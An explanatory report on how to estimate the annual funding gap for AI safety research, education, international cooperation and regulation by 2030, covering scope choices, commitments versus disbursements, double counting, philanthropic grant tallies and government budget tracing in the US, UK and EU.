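# Estimating the annual funding AI safety, research, education and regulation will need by 2030, and the size of the gap

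## What a funding gap estimate measures

A funding gap estimate measures how much more money a cause needs in a given year than it is likely to get. Aid agencies and governments have long made such estimates for schools, vaccines and flood defences. Estimates for AI safety, the field that tries to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence systems, are recent, and there is no agreed method for making them.

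The arithmetic fits on one line:

gap = need − expected spending

The need is what reaching a stated goal would cost in a given year. Expected spending is what funders, companies and governments will probably spend that year if nobody makes new decisions. Both figures have to cover the same year and activities and use the same prices, or the difference between them means very little.

In an invented example, a government wants 200 people testing advanced AI models in 2030. Each person's "loaded cost", which covers salary, taxes, office space, equipment and management, is $400,000 a year in 2026 prices, so the need is $80 million. The agency's budget plan shows $33.8 million for 2030, in 2030 prices. At 3% annual inflation, that is worth roughly $30 million in 2026 prices. Of that, $5 million pays for a team chasing online fraud, which the need doesn't include. Comparable spending is therefore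 $25 million and the gap is $55 million, almost a fifth more than the $46.2 million found by subtracting the plan's figure directly from the need.

Gap estimates in established fields can be loose too. Carbon Brief's *Five charts which explain the ‘gap’ in finance for climate adaptation* (2025) describes the latest estimate from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). UNEP calculates that developing countries will need $310–365 billion a year by 2035 and subtracts the $26 billion that rich countries provided in 2023, which leaves a gap of $284–339 billion. This implicitly assumes that rich countries will provide the same amount in 2035 as in 2023. Adaptation finance grew by 7% a year between 2019 and 2023. At that rate it would reach about $59 billion in 2035, and the gap would be nearer $251–306 billion. UNEP expects aid cuts to reduce funding, so $26 billion may still be a reasonable guess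 for 2035. The estimate also leaves out domestic and private spending, which already covers some of the gap.

### Four kinds of activity

The spending falls into four categories. Research means finding out how AI systems fail or do damage, and how to prevent this. For example, Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* includes a project in which the nonprofit SecureBio tests whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. The money comes from an industry body's pooled fund of over $10 million.

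Public education and engagement means explaining AI's risks to people outside the field and finding out what they want done. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, pays creators to make videos and other content about AI safety, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running list of the field's funders. It is harder to decide whether general AI lessons belong in this category. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a 2025 US executive order that set up a White House task force to bring AI concepts into classrooms and build an "AI-ready workforce". Counting that work as safety education makes the category look much better funded.

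International cooperation covers talks, shared institutions and agreements between countries. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page lists $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from different countries to work on AI risk. Regulation means writing rules and making companies follow them. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to disclose safety protocols and incident reports, and staff are needed to read them.

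Many projects fit two of these categories. GovAI, a research organisation, has developed frameworks for outside reviewers to check whether AI companies keep to their own safety commitments, which is research that serves regulation. The UN's new scientific panel on AI is both research and international cooperation. BlueDot Impact runs courses for people who want to work in the field, so its budget arguably belongs with research rather than education. Funders' own labels don't resolve the overlap. The Packard Foundation filed its 2025 grant for the dialogues under "Special Initiatives" and the 2026 one under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance".

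Which category an activity is placed in matters less than using the same category in both the need estimate and the spending count. If the need estimate lists compliance reviews under regulation but the spending count lists GovAI under research, the comparison will show a false shortage in regulation and a false surplus in research.

### Strict and broad AI safety

A bigger choice is how broadly to define "AI safety." Strict AI safety is work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, such as AI-assisted biological attacks or systems that escape human control. Broad AI safety also includes work on present harms such as bias, fraud, loss of privacy and unreliable products.

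*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the strict tradition to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who approached advanced AI as a threat to human existence. It also notes the influence of effective altruism, a movement that treats such threats as a long-term moral priority. Work on fairness and accountability developed in a largely separate community. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that this separation is a mistake, and that a project counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whatever the size of the harm. They concede that many safety researchers and organisations don't talk or act that way, and point out that the boundary affects which research gets priority. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) makes a similar case and adds that a broader framing could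 bring the field more money.

A gap estimate has to use the same definition of the field for need and for spending, even if people still disagree about which definition is right. For example, the European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* announces money for public interest groups working on AI's place in society, which belongs in a broad count and probably not in a strict one. Subtracting strict spending from broad need gives an enormous gap, while subtracting broad spending from strict need may give none. Estimates of current spending already differ widely. PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, puts strict philanthropic funding in 2025 at $0.22 billion, while Manifund's list has a single funder, Coefficient Giving, donating $409 million that year.

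Some work serves both safety and ordinary product development. The standard example is training on human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reasonably list the technique among research on preventing harm, since developers use it to make models refuse dangerous requests. It also makes a chatbot more pleasant and useful, which is what customers pay for.

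*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how much safety tests overlap with tests of general ability. It combined chat models' results on twelve general-ability tests into one capability score per model, then checked how closely various safety tests correlated with that score. Two tests of how well a model satisfies human preferences, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, correlated with it at 78.7% and 62.1%. General-ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. A company could therefore raise its "alignment" results simply by building a more capable model, and then describe the money it spent doing so as safety spending.

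Those results concern test scores from 2024, not budgets, and they don't show that human feedback does nothing for safety. Researchers who worked on the technique defend it as a basic step that harder safety methods build on. Critics reply that it helped make chatbots commercially successful and so sped up the race to build stronger systems. They could both be right. One workable rule is to exclude from a strict count whatever the company would have paid for anyway, and to list doubtful items separately so that others can add them back.

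### What a sum of money refers to

Even with the scope fixed, two figures in dollars may not be the same kind of thing.

An estimate of the 2030 funding gap needs to compare the money needed in that year with the money provided in that year, not with a total accumulated over several years. Stanford HAI counts about $20.4 billion of US public spending on AI of every kind from 2013 to 2024, including about $5.9 billion in 2024. Its summary compares the twelve-year total with private US investment in 2025 alone, $285.9 billion, a ratio of 14 to 1. Using 2024 figures for both public spending and private investment gives a ratio closer to 19 to 1.

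A commitment is a promise of money, often over several years, and a disbursement is money paid out. By late September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had announced $815 million of commitments across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million, according to press reports that Manifund cites. An annual estimate also has to spread multi-year pledges over their term. The German investor Jan Beckers has committed €50 million to AI safety over three to seven years, or about €7 million to €17 million a year. Figures for public contracts can also exceed actual spending, because European framework agreements, a kind of multi-year umbrella contract, typically report the maximum that an agency may spend.

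Nominal figures use the prices of their own year, and inflation-adjusted ones use the prices of a single base year. UNEP's adaptation need of $310–365 billion is in 2023 prices; at 3% inflation a year, the same work would need $440–520 billion in 2035 money. Adjusting AI funding is difficult because no index of AI-specific prices exists, so Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026) uses US consumer prices to convert to 2021 dollars. The result shows what else the money could have bought, but not how much AI it bought. The same problem applies to safety budgets, which go largely on researchers' salaries and computing time, because these costs may not rise in line with consumer prices.

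Double counting is counting the same money twice, usually once when a funder gives it and again when the recipient reports it. The research nonprofit FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had secured over $30 million of commitments in 2025, with Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences among the main supporters. Adding this to those funders' own totals would count their contributions twice. Manifund warns that its own table includes some money in more than one row, though it doubts that this changes the overall picture much. An estimate can avoid double counting by including only what funders pay out or only what the organisations at the end of the funding chain spend.

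### Who makes these estimates

Funders use gap estimates to decide how much to give and to persuade other donors to contribute. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, since renamed Coefficient Giving, promoted in a newsletter an argument by two of its leaders that AI safety and security need more philanthropic money. Campaigners want the figure for public argument, because a large need next to a small budget makes an easy headline. Economists tend to start from the size of the risk and work out how much a society should be willing to pay to reduce it. Their main interest is the need, and the gap is a by-product.

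Governments and international bodies use gap estimates for planning and negotiation. UNEP's *Slow climate adaptation threatening lives and economies* (2025) says the agency released its gap report to inform negotiations at that year's climate summit. A government may also set a target without an estimate, as the European Union did with its €20 billion a year for AI investment in general.

Critics of the field use the same subtraction to argue that the money is misallocated. Some say research nonprofits have plenty while lobbying groups have too little. Others think work on catastrophic risk already gets too large a share, and work on present harms too small a one.

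A funder looking for partners benefits from a large estimate of the gap, and an opponent of more spending benefits from a small one. These incentives don't make either figure wrong, but they are a reason to check which scope and baseline each side chose. Some modellers try to prevent misuse of their figures. PierreChuzeville, for example, calls the projection of incoming donations a scenario model, "not a forecast, committed capital or a fundraising target".

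### Scale, and the order of work

Worldwide corporate investment in AI reached $581.7 billion in 2025, more than double the year before, according to Stanford HAI. About $214 billion of that was mergers and acquisitions, where much of the money passes between owners and funds no new work. *Gartner expects global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026* (Kitson, 2026) gives a figure of $2.7 trillion for 2026, but this is a forecast of what buyers spend, including on servers, networking and devices. A safety budget of half a billion dollars would be less than 0.1% of the corporate investment figure. The field is tiny by that measure, though the ratio alone doesn't show how big it should be.

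An estimate for 2030 goes in six steps, and the order matters:

1. Fix the scope: strict or broad, which of the four categories, which countries, which year's prices. Choosing it later invites choosing whichever scope gives the preferred answer.
2. Count present spending within that scope, as money paid out in one year, at one level of the funding chain.
3. Derive the need from a stated goal, without looking at how much money happens to be available.
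4. Project both to 2030. Spending may grow by then, and so may the need if AI systems become more capable or more widely used.
5. Subtract, category by category before adding up, so that a surplus in research doesn't cover for a shortage in regulation.
6. Test the result by changing one assumption at a time, starting with the scope and the growth rate of spending, and report how far the gap moves.

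## Counting philanthropic grants

Philanthropy is the easiest part of AI safety spending to count, because many foundations publish their individual grants. But two careful estimates for the same year can still differ by more than $100 million. Most of the difference comes from decisions about how to date grants, which ones to label as AI safety, and how to count money that passes through intermediaries.

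### How the count works

The first step is to collect grant records. Some funders keep public databases that list every grant. American nonprofits also file a yearly tax return, Form 990, which is public but usually appears long after the money has moved. Other funders publish only a total, perhaps in a blog post or a job advert. Recipients' announcements supply some of the missing figures, but *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* doesn't give the amount from each of the five main supporters it names, so nobody can match the total to those funders' own records.

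A multi-year grant can be counted in full in the year it was awarded or spread over the years it covers. In 2025 Coefficient Giving awarded the training organisation BlueDot Impact $25.6 million over three years, according to Manifund. That counts as $25.6 million in 2025 by award date, or about $8.5 million a year if spread evenly. Using award dates is simpler, but it makes annual totals fluctuate more. In 2021, for example, Open Philanthropy (Coefficient's former name) made a single $11 million grant that had to last a Berkeley research centre five years.

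Tagging each grant by purpose is difficult. In November 2026 the prediction market site Manifold Markets said that donors on Lightcone Commons, a platform where several funders pay for projects jointly, had agreed to give it $275,000. Someone who thinks better forecasting makes AI safer would count that as AI safety funding, but someone using a strict definition probably wouldn't. BlueDot's small grants go to both AI safety and biosecurity, and its published totals don't separate the two.

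Some funders also give money to other funders. In 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy and paid out $6.67 million in all. Anyone adding the two funders' grants together has to subtract the $3.1 million from one total to avoid counting it twice.

Nobody reports the remaining money. Anyone estimating the total has to guess this amount from a funder's plans, its past giving or private conversations, and should label it as a guess.

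### Trace

Manifund runs a database called Trace that does all of this. According to *Announcing Trace*, the August 2026 launch post, it covers $2.8 billion of AI safety funding going back to 2003, in more than 4,500 grants from over 700 funders to over 1,800 recipients. The team built it because they kept needing to know how much an organisation had raised and when, and no existing list was complete enough.

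On Trace's information page, Manifund lists 23 sources in use and two more planned. They include the databases of Coefficient Giving and other large funders, Form 990 filings, the archived website of the bankrupt FTX exchange's charity, announcements by recipients, and the donations of at least one private individual. Programs regularly collect data from most of these sources. One source is the UK government's AI Security Institute, so the total isn't purely philanthropic. Another is an older donations database whose creator, Vipul Naik, asked Manifund to warn users that nobody has fully vetted its data.

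An AI system assigns most of the purpose tags, and Manifund warns that some may be wrong. Anyone who wants an AI safety total has to filter by these tags, because Manifund copied whole databases into Trace, including many grants for animal welfare and other causes. Random mistakes would partly cancel out over thousands of small grants, but one wrong tag on a $20 million grant would noticeably change the year's total. A sensible check is to review the tags on only the fifty largest grants by hand.

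For funders that don't report, Trace uses lump estimates, which Manifund calls its "best guesses". The figures for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which pools money from several donors to fill urgent gaps, show how rough these estimates can be. Trace lists AISTOF's giving as $15 million in 2025, $25 million in 2026 and $47 million in total, but can itemise only 9% of that total. AISTOF says only that it has raised more than $30 million. Manifund's own funder list has $40 million for AISTOF in 2026, based on private communications. That is $15 million more than the figure in Trace, which Manifund also produces.

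By 1 November 2026, Trace listed more than 4,900 grants totalling $3.5 billion, an increase of $700 million and roughly 400 grants in about three months. Some of the increase is new giving, but a growing database also adds old grants and new estimates, so the increase doesn't measure what funders spent over the autumn.

### A worked sum for 2025 and 2026

For a yearly figure, the AI Safety Funder Bulletin is easier to use than Trace. Its table of 1 November 2026 gives each funder's amount for 2025 and expected amount for 2026. The columns add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, though Manifund doesn't print these totals. The table below repeats those figures in millions of dollars and adds a low figure for 2026, which uses the most cautious number the evidence allows.

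| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Low figure for 2026 | Reason for the low figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 850 | May include biosecurity |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 130 | Grants it was finalising in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | 60 | Target withdrawn; 2025 level |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 30 | A ceiling for several causes; 2025 level |
| Astralis Foundation | unknown | 100 | 60 | Raised by August |
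| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | 63 | Amount recommended |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | 43 | About 2 comes from the Long-Term Future Fund |
| AISTOF | 15 | 40 | 25 | Trace's estimate |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 10 | Total unpublished; 2025 level |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | 0 | Partly Coefficient's money |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | unknown | 10 | 2 | Launched in September |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | 5 | About 3 comes from AISTOF |
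| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 4 | 4 | No change |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** | **1,282** | |

Coefficient Giving's row matters most. Manifund describes the $1 billion as an allocation to catastrophic risks in general, which would include engineered pandemics. But in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a September 2026 post, the head of Coefficient's work in those areas expects to commit over $1 billion this year to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training people). The post lists biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million so far. Coefficient's own breakdown is better evidence than Manifund's summary, so the low figure of $850 million is probably too low. Using the full $1 billion instead raises the low total to about $1.43 billion.

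That billion is in commitments, though, many of which cover more than one year. Coefficient's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. The two grants total about $138 million, or about $58 million a year. Assuming every Coefficient grant is spread evenly over two years, its spending in 2026 would be half of this year's billion plus half of the $351 million it committed in 2025, or about $675 million. On that assumption, the low total would be roughly $1.1 billion.

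The $250 million figure for the OpenAI Foundation is Manifund's estimate. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million of grants in "AI resilience" and planned to invest over $1 billion across several programmes in the next year. By November it still hadn't named the recipients of the $130 million. The foundation's resilience category includes biological defence, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people, so only part of the $130 million would belong in a strict count.

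Longview Philanthropy mostly advises rich donors on where to give, and its 2026 total is uncertain enough to need a wide range. The $200 million figure comes from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. A job advert, also since removed, said only that 2026 would be "substantially bigger" than 2025. Manifund's summer table listed $350 million, because Manifund saw a total on Longview's website rise from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June and doubled the increase to cover a full year. If that total is what it appears to be, Longview had already moved $177 million by June, and the low figure of $60 million is much too low.

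The other large rows have less serious problems. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give "up to" $100 million across focus areas that include animal welfare. Astralis, which pools money from donors in several countries, planned to "mobilize" about $100 million in 2026, but it aims to grant $100 million in 2027. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, funded mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and, this year, also by Dustin Moskovitz, publishes the grants it recommends rather than the amounts paid. It cut its 2026 total by about $1.4 million within weeks of announcing it, and publicly withdrew one of the recommendations. Lightcone's $45 million was a forecast, but Lightcone Commons has since announced that its first round of grants is final, so a newer count can use the actual grants for that round.

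Some of these funders pay through others or run programmes together. Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic jointly run *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, which offers around $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer. If both include the full amount in their totals, the table counts it twice. AISTOF made $2.77 million of grants through Manifund in the first ten months of 2026, the Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into Lightcone's first round, and Coefficient supports BlueDot. Even if all of BlueDot's $11 million came from Coefficient, these overlaps would add up to about $26 million, or 1.4% of the 2026 column. Manifund's view that double counting doesn't change the overall picture is correct for the visible overlaps.

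Overlap between donors and their advisers could be larger. Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion to all causes in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, supplies most of Coefficient's money. If one of the other donors also publishes its own grants, the same dollars can appear under both names, and outsiders can't easily spot the duplication.

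The table also leaves out some funding. The Future of Life Institute listed eight grants worth $7.08 million for 2025. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* reports over $1 million from one of its funds. Nvidia has promised the UK computing time for research on the safety and security of AI agents, which it values at $250 million over five years. At that valuation, the pledge would be one of the larger rows in the table.

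The 2025 column is firmer because the year is over. A low estimate of about $480 million counts Coefficient at $324 million, the amount in its AI fund alone, and removes the $1.75 million that AISTOF gave through Manifund. A high estimate of about $590 million keeps Coefficient at $409 million, adds the Future of Life Institute, and fills in the blank for Astralis with about $20 million, guessing that 2025 fell within the 18 months in which it deployed its first $30 million. Both estimates are more than double the $220 million baseline for 2025 in PierreChuzeville's narrower model.

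The 2026 total in the summer version of the table is about $1.8 billion, almost the same as in November, because large changes to individual entries happened to nearly cancel out. Between the two versions, Longview's figure dropped by $150 million, the figures for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone each more than doubled, and Astralis was added with $100 million.

### Errors in a single funder's records

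Coefficient Giving publishes more than most funders, so it is a good test of how reliable public records are. Its 2025 grants fall mainly into two public funds. The Navigating Transformative AI Fund lists 189 grants worth $324.3 million, and the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund lists 43 worth $85.0 million. Manifund's $409 million figure is the sum of the two. But the second fund supports "cross-cutting and foundational work" on catastrophic risks of all kinds, according to a copy of its description on Longterm Wiki, so some of the $85 million has little to do with AI.

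Coefficient Giving reports a third figure, $351 million, for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025. This is $27 million more than the AI fund's total, but less than the two funds' combined total. The extra $27 million may be fieldbuilding grants from the second fund or grants missing from the database. The description also doesn't mention AI policy, which Coefficient funds as well, so the three figures may not cover the same work. The highest figure exceeds the lowest by $85 million, or about a quarter.

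The public records also change after the year has ended, so a year's total depends on when the database was downloaded. In the second half of September 2026, the Opportunities Fund's total for 2025 fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million, apparently because Coefficient had re-dated or reclassified some grants.

The database is much less complete for the current year. In July 2026 Coefficient announced its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Manifund couldn't find that grant in the database, nor the Redwood grant, nor a $10 million grant for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. The three grants total at least $240 million, which would roughly double the $240.6 million the AI fund listed for 2026. Coefficient also says it committed $352 million in August alone, more than both public funds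 had listed for the year to date.

Coefficient announced the missing grants itself, so their absence from the database doesn't suggest concealment. Databases lag most when giving is growing fast, which is also when people most want a current figure. It seems best to take the yearly total from the funder's own statement, use the database to split it by purpose, and record the download date.

Smaller funders' public grant lists are also incomplete. The Long-Term Future Fund's public database lists 700 grants worth $30.6 million, while the fund's own payout chart shows 823 worth $35.5 million, so the database is missing about 14% of the money. The two sources match to the dollar for 2025. BlueDot's browsable list has 851 small grants worth $2.09 million, but its headline figures are 1,181 grants and $3.5 million.

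### Earlier counts

The first estimates of annual spending in the field were $50 million or less. The Centre for Effective Altruism put all AI safety spending in 2017 at about $9 million. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated about $40 million for 2019, but it counted only donors in the effective altruism movement and relied on Open Philanthropy's grants database. For 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that $10 million to $50 million went to work on reducing the risk from AI.

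These numbers can't be read as a trend in the field's growth, because one covers everyone and another covers only a single movement. Ord's range is also so wide that spending could have fallen by three quarters since 2019 or risen by a quarter.

By 2023, Open Philanthropy was spending about $46 million a year on AI safety, the Survival and Flourishing Fund about $30 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund a little over $4 million. Those figures cover research on risks from advanced AI. They exclude work on fairness, privacy and disinformation, as well as university budgets, small donors and safety staff at AI companies. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient, reports spending $168 million in 2024, nearly four times its 2023 figure. Some of the increase is real growth, but part of it may come from counting more kinds of work, since the newer figure is based on internal records and explicitly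 includes security and fieldbuilding.

### All-time totals, and the argument over them

Public debate mostly uses all-time totals, which are bigger. In October 2026 Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture and a prominent critic of the field, published a map of its funding that came to $2.879 billion. Trace's total at launch was similar, at $2.8 billion, but the two figures don't confirm each other because they measure different things. Trace adds up grants since 2003, plus lump estimates for some funders, while Weiss-Blatt's map includes both past and projected money. If the two had the same scope, the projections should have pushed the map's total well above Trace's.

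Neither Trace's total nor the map's is a yearly figure. Dividing Trace's $2.8 billion by the 23 years it covers gives about $120 million a year, which is over ten times what the field spent in 2017 and about a quarter of the lowest count for 2025. The map's total includes money that nobody has spent yet, which would have to be subtracted before calculating a yearly average.

A post preserved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space* corrects two of Weiss-Blatt's earlier totals, from $500 million and $883 million to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. The whole difference is a single gift of $665 million to the Future of Life Institute, made in cryptocurrency in 2021. It is fair to include the gift in a count of how much donors have given, but it is a poor guide to yearly spending because the institute can hold the money for decades. The institute's listed grants for 2025 were about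 1% of the gift, though it also pays for its own campaigns.

Critics use such totals to argue that the field is rich and that its influence is bought. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited Weiss-Blatt's research to claim that public distrust of AI is manufactured. The research traces more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn and the convicted founder of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried. Funding is indeed concentrated, with Coefficient alone accounting for 72% of the Bulletin's 2025 column. But a sum spread over many years, much of it for technical research, doesn't show that money caused the distrust. Someone would have to separate out the money for public campaigns and show that it changed opinions.

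A more extreme version comes from the Bull Moose Project, a political group. *The New York Post* reported its claim that a network of donors around Coefficient has already spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged $37.8 billion more. The same report puts donations to candidates, "dark money" groups and AI safety organisations at $611 million, about a tenth of the $5.9 billion. The commentary *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the Post's presentation deceptive. The $5.9 billion is hard to reach by counting AI safety grants, since Trace finds $3.5 billion from all funders in all years. It is much easier to reach by counting these donors' gifts to all causes. Only about 12% of the roughly $2.8 billion that Open Philanthropy had donated by 2024 went to AI safety, and the rest went to other causes, such as malaria nets.

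These arguments also tend to ignore money on the other side. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, describe an industry-backed political fund that began with more than $100 million from investors and a co-founder of OpenAI to discourage AI regulation. They also report that by October 2026 the fund had stopped attracting donations and safety groups had become a major force in election funding. The critics have a point about political money, but they shouldn't support it with an all-time total that consists largely of research grants.

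Funders use similar data to argue that the field has little money. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that climate philanthropy in 2023, roughly $9–15 billion, was about 20 times as large as philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024. That ratio implies $450–750 million for AI safety, which is hard to reconcile with the funders' own figures. Coefficient's $168 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $41 million and at most $30 million from Longview add up to about $240 million. Either the comparison used a much broader scope, or climate philanthropy was closer to 40–60 times as large.

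The comparison has also quickly become outdated. The same climate figure is 16 to 27 times the Bulletin's $566 million for 2025, and between 5 and 12 times the 2026 figures, which range from the low total to the full $1.85 billion. A ratio to climate giving can't show what AI safety needs, since climate philanthropy might itself be too small or too large. The ratio also leaves out funding from governments and companies.

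Coefficient Giving has an interest here, because it advises donors who give more than $250,000 a year and wants more of them. By September 2026 it had changed its account of the shortage, saying that staff time was the main limit on its grantmaking and that there were more promising projects than people to work on them. It was also preparing for a possible wave of new donors.

The older argument still partly holds for some organisations. Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees don't want any single funder to supply most of their money, and Coefficient points out that a group working on European policy benefits from recognisably European donors. Such a group can be short of money even in a year when the field's total funding triples.

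## Counting government and international spending

Governments publish more about their finances than foundations do, but they report spending by department and programme, and AI safety spending is usually spread across several of each. Even for the UK's public body for testing advanced AI, one of the best known of its kind, outsiders have to estimate the yearly budget by dividing a multi-year total by a guess at the number of years it covers.

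### Three ways to find the money

The simplest method is to find the lines in budget documents that concern AI safety, which works when a legislature names the activity. For the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, the US Congress told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement laboratory, to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* quotes the wording, which also provides "up to" $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the unit that tests advanced models.

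The method fails when a budget line combines AI with other spending. The *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26* from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology puts AI under the same heading as broadband, the communications regulator Ofcom and the privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. The heading had £108.4 million for day-to-day spending and £238.3 million for capital in 2025–26, but those totals don't show how much went to AI, let alone to AI safety.

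A second method is to search records of contracts and grants for AI terms, which can find projects that no budget line mentions. *From Frameworks to Factories* (Warso and Keseru, 2026), a study for the think tank Open Future, describes a 2021 trial in which the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, searched 13 databases of government research funding this way. Funders used to describe projects as "machine learning" or "computer vision" and now tend to call them all "AI", so some of the growth found by searching only for "artificial intelligence" will be relabelling. Searching for safety projects is harder still, because "alignment" also appears in grants on genetics and optics.

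Searches of awards also miss work that a government does itself, since salaries for an agency's own staff are neither contracts nor grants. This omission is serious because safety institutes rely heavily on in-house experts.

The third method multiplies a wider budget by an estimated AI share. Suppose a government spends €500 million on digital research and an analyst thinks 8% of it concerns AI. The estimate is €40 million, but a plausible range of 4% to 12% would give anything from €20 million to €60 million. The OECD and the European Commission use a version of this method, with shares based on patents and education statistics. The method covers spending that isn't labelled as AI, but it can't identify individual projects. To estimate safety spending, an analyst also has to guess how much of the AI spending goes to safety, with much less data to support the guess.

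Budget lines are the best starting point for a strict count, since there are few safety bodies and governments usually announce how much funding these bodies get. Searches can then add research grants. The share method is mainly useful for broad programmes such as schooling, where no other method works.

### The AI Index's $20.4 billion

Stanford HAI used the second method to count about $20.4 billion in US public spending on AI from 2013 to 2024, across almost 26,000 awards. The total consists of $15.9 billion in grants, $3.9 billion in contracts and about $650 million in "other transaction agreements", which are flexible deals that agencies often use for research and prototypes.

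Stanford HAI looked for when AI-related work first appears in each award and counted only the money obligated after that. For example, if an agency signed a $10 million data-processing contract in 2015 and added $3 million for machine learning in 2020, the count would include only the $3 million. Counting both amounts would greatly overstate early AI spending. Stanford HAI also adjusted for early "de-obligations", in which an agency takes back money it had set aside.

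The rule seems sensible, but it can overcount in later years. If the same agency added another $5 million for ordinary servers in 2022, the rule as described would include that too. Stanford HAI doesn't give the search terms in its chapter, so outsiders can't check which awards it counted as AI. It also calls the $20.4 billion spending, although the figure is a sum of obligations, which are binding promises to pay.

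Probably very little of the money is for safety. The Department of Health and Human Services, which funds medical research, made about 42% of the grants by value, and the National Science Foundation made about 38%. The Department of Defense accounted for 74% of the $810 million in contracts and other agreements in 2024. Some of the science grants probably pay for safety research, but the published breakdown doesn't list them separately.

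Comparing this twelve-year total with a single year of private investment, $285.9 billion in 2025, becomes more misleading as the total covers more years. If Stanford HAI extended the total to 2030, the ratio of 14 to 1 would shrink even if no agency raised its annual budget. The annual average, $1.7 billion, is also misleading. It is less than a third of the $5.9 billion for 2024 because 72% of the money came in the last three years.

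Dividing the 2025 private investment figure by the $5.9 billion for 2024 gives a ratio of about 49 to 1, which is too high because private investment grew sharply between those years. The same-year ratio of about 19 to 1 is fairer, but it still compares different things. Private investment is money that companies receive and may spend over several years, while a federal grant pays for a particular piece of work.

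Stanford HAI presents US and European public spending on AI separately because the totals aren't directly comparable. The European total, about $3.7 billion from 2013 to 2024, covers only contracts, because data on grants isn't consistently available. The US total is more than five times as large with grants included, but without them it is about $4.6 billion, only a quarter more than Europe's. The true difference in contract spending is probably larger, because many of the European figures are contract ceilings.

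### Tracing EU money

Warso and Keseru examined whether the European Union's AI spending, excluding member states' national budgets, can be tracked, but they did not produce a total. They went through the EU's programmes and databases one by one and found that each labels AI differently or doesn't label it at all.

| Programme | What it funds | Can outsiders pick out the AI money? |
|---|---|---|
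| Horizon Europe | Research grants | Partly, because its project database tags research topics |
| Digital Europe | Grants and purchases | Yes, for one budget line named "Artificial Intelligence" |
| Regional and social funds | Projects that national authorities choose | No, the spending codes have no AI category |
| Recovery and Resilience Facility | Payments to governments that meet agreed milestones | Mostly not; each country lists its 100 largest recipients |
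| InvestEU | Guarantees that support loans and investments | Partly; one list tags funds by topic, another names companies without amounts |
| European Defence Fund | Military research | AI is a growing part of wider projects |

Digital Europe has the most clearly labelled AI spending, but the label covers only what the programme's designers put under it, so it misses AI projects funded through health or regional development. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, runs the "AI Factories", which give researchers and companies computing power. It draws on both Horizon Europe and Digital Europe, so adding all three budgets counts some of the money twice.

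The data is also published late and in formats that are hard to use. The Commission has until 30 June to publish the previous year's payments in its Financial Transparency System, and when Warso and Keseru wrote in June 2026, the latest available data was for 2024. The European Investment Fund publishes its lists as PDFs. It names companies that received money through investment funds, but doesn't say how much each got or which fund paid.

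Large announcements are harder to use than the databases. In February 2025 the Commission set a target of €200 billion for AI investment, none of which should enter a count of present spending. Private firms are supposed to provide €150 billion, and they tied their pledge to a two-year delay to parts of the EU's AI Act. The remaining €50 billion includes a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories" (very large computing sites), whose legal and financial structure was still unsettled in June 2026.

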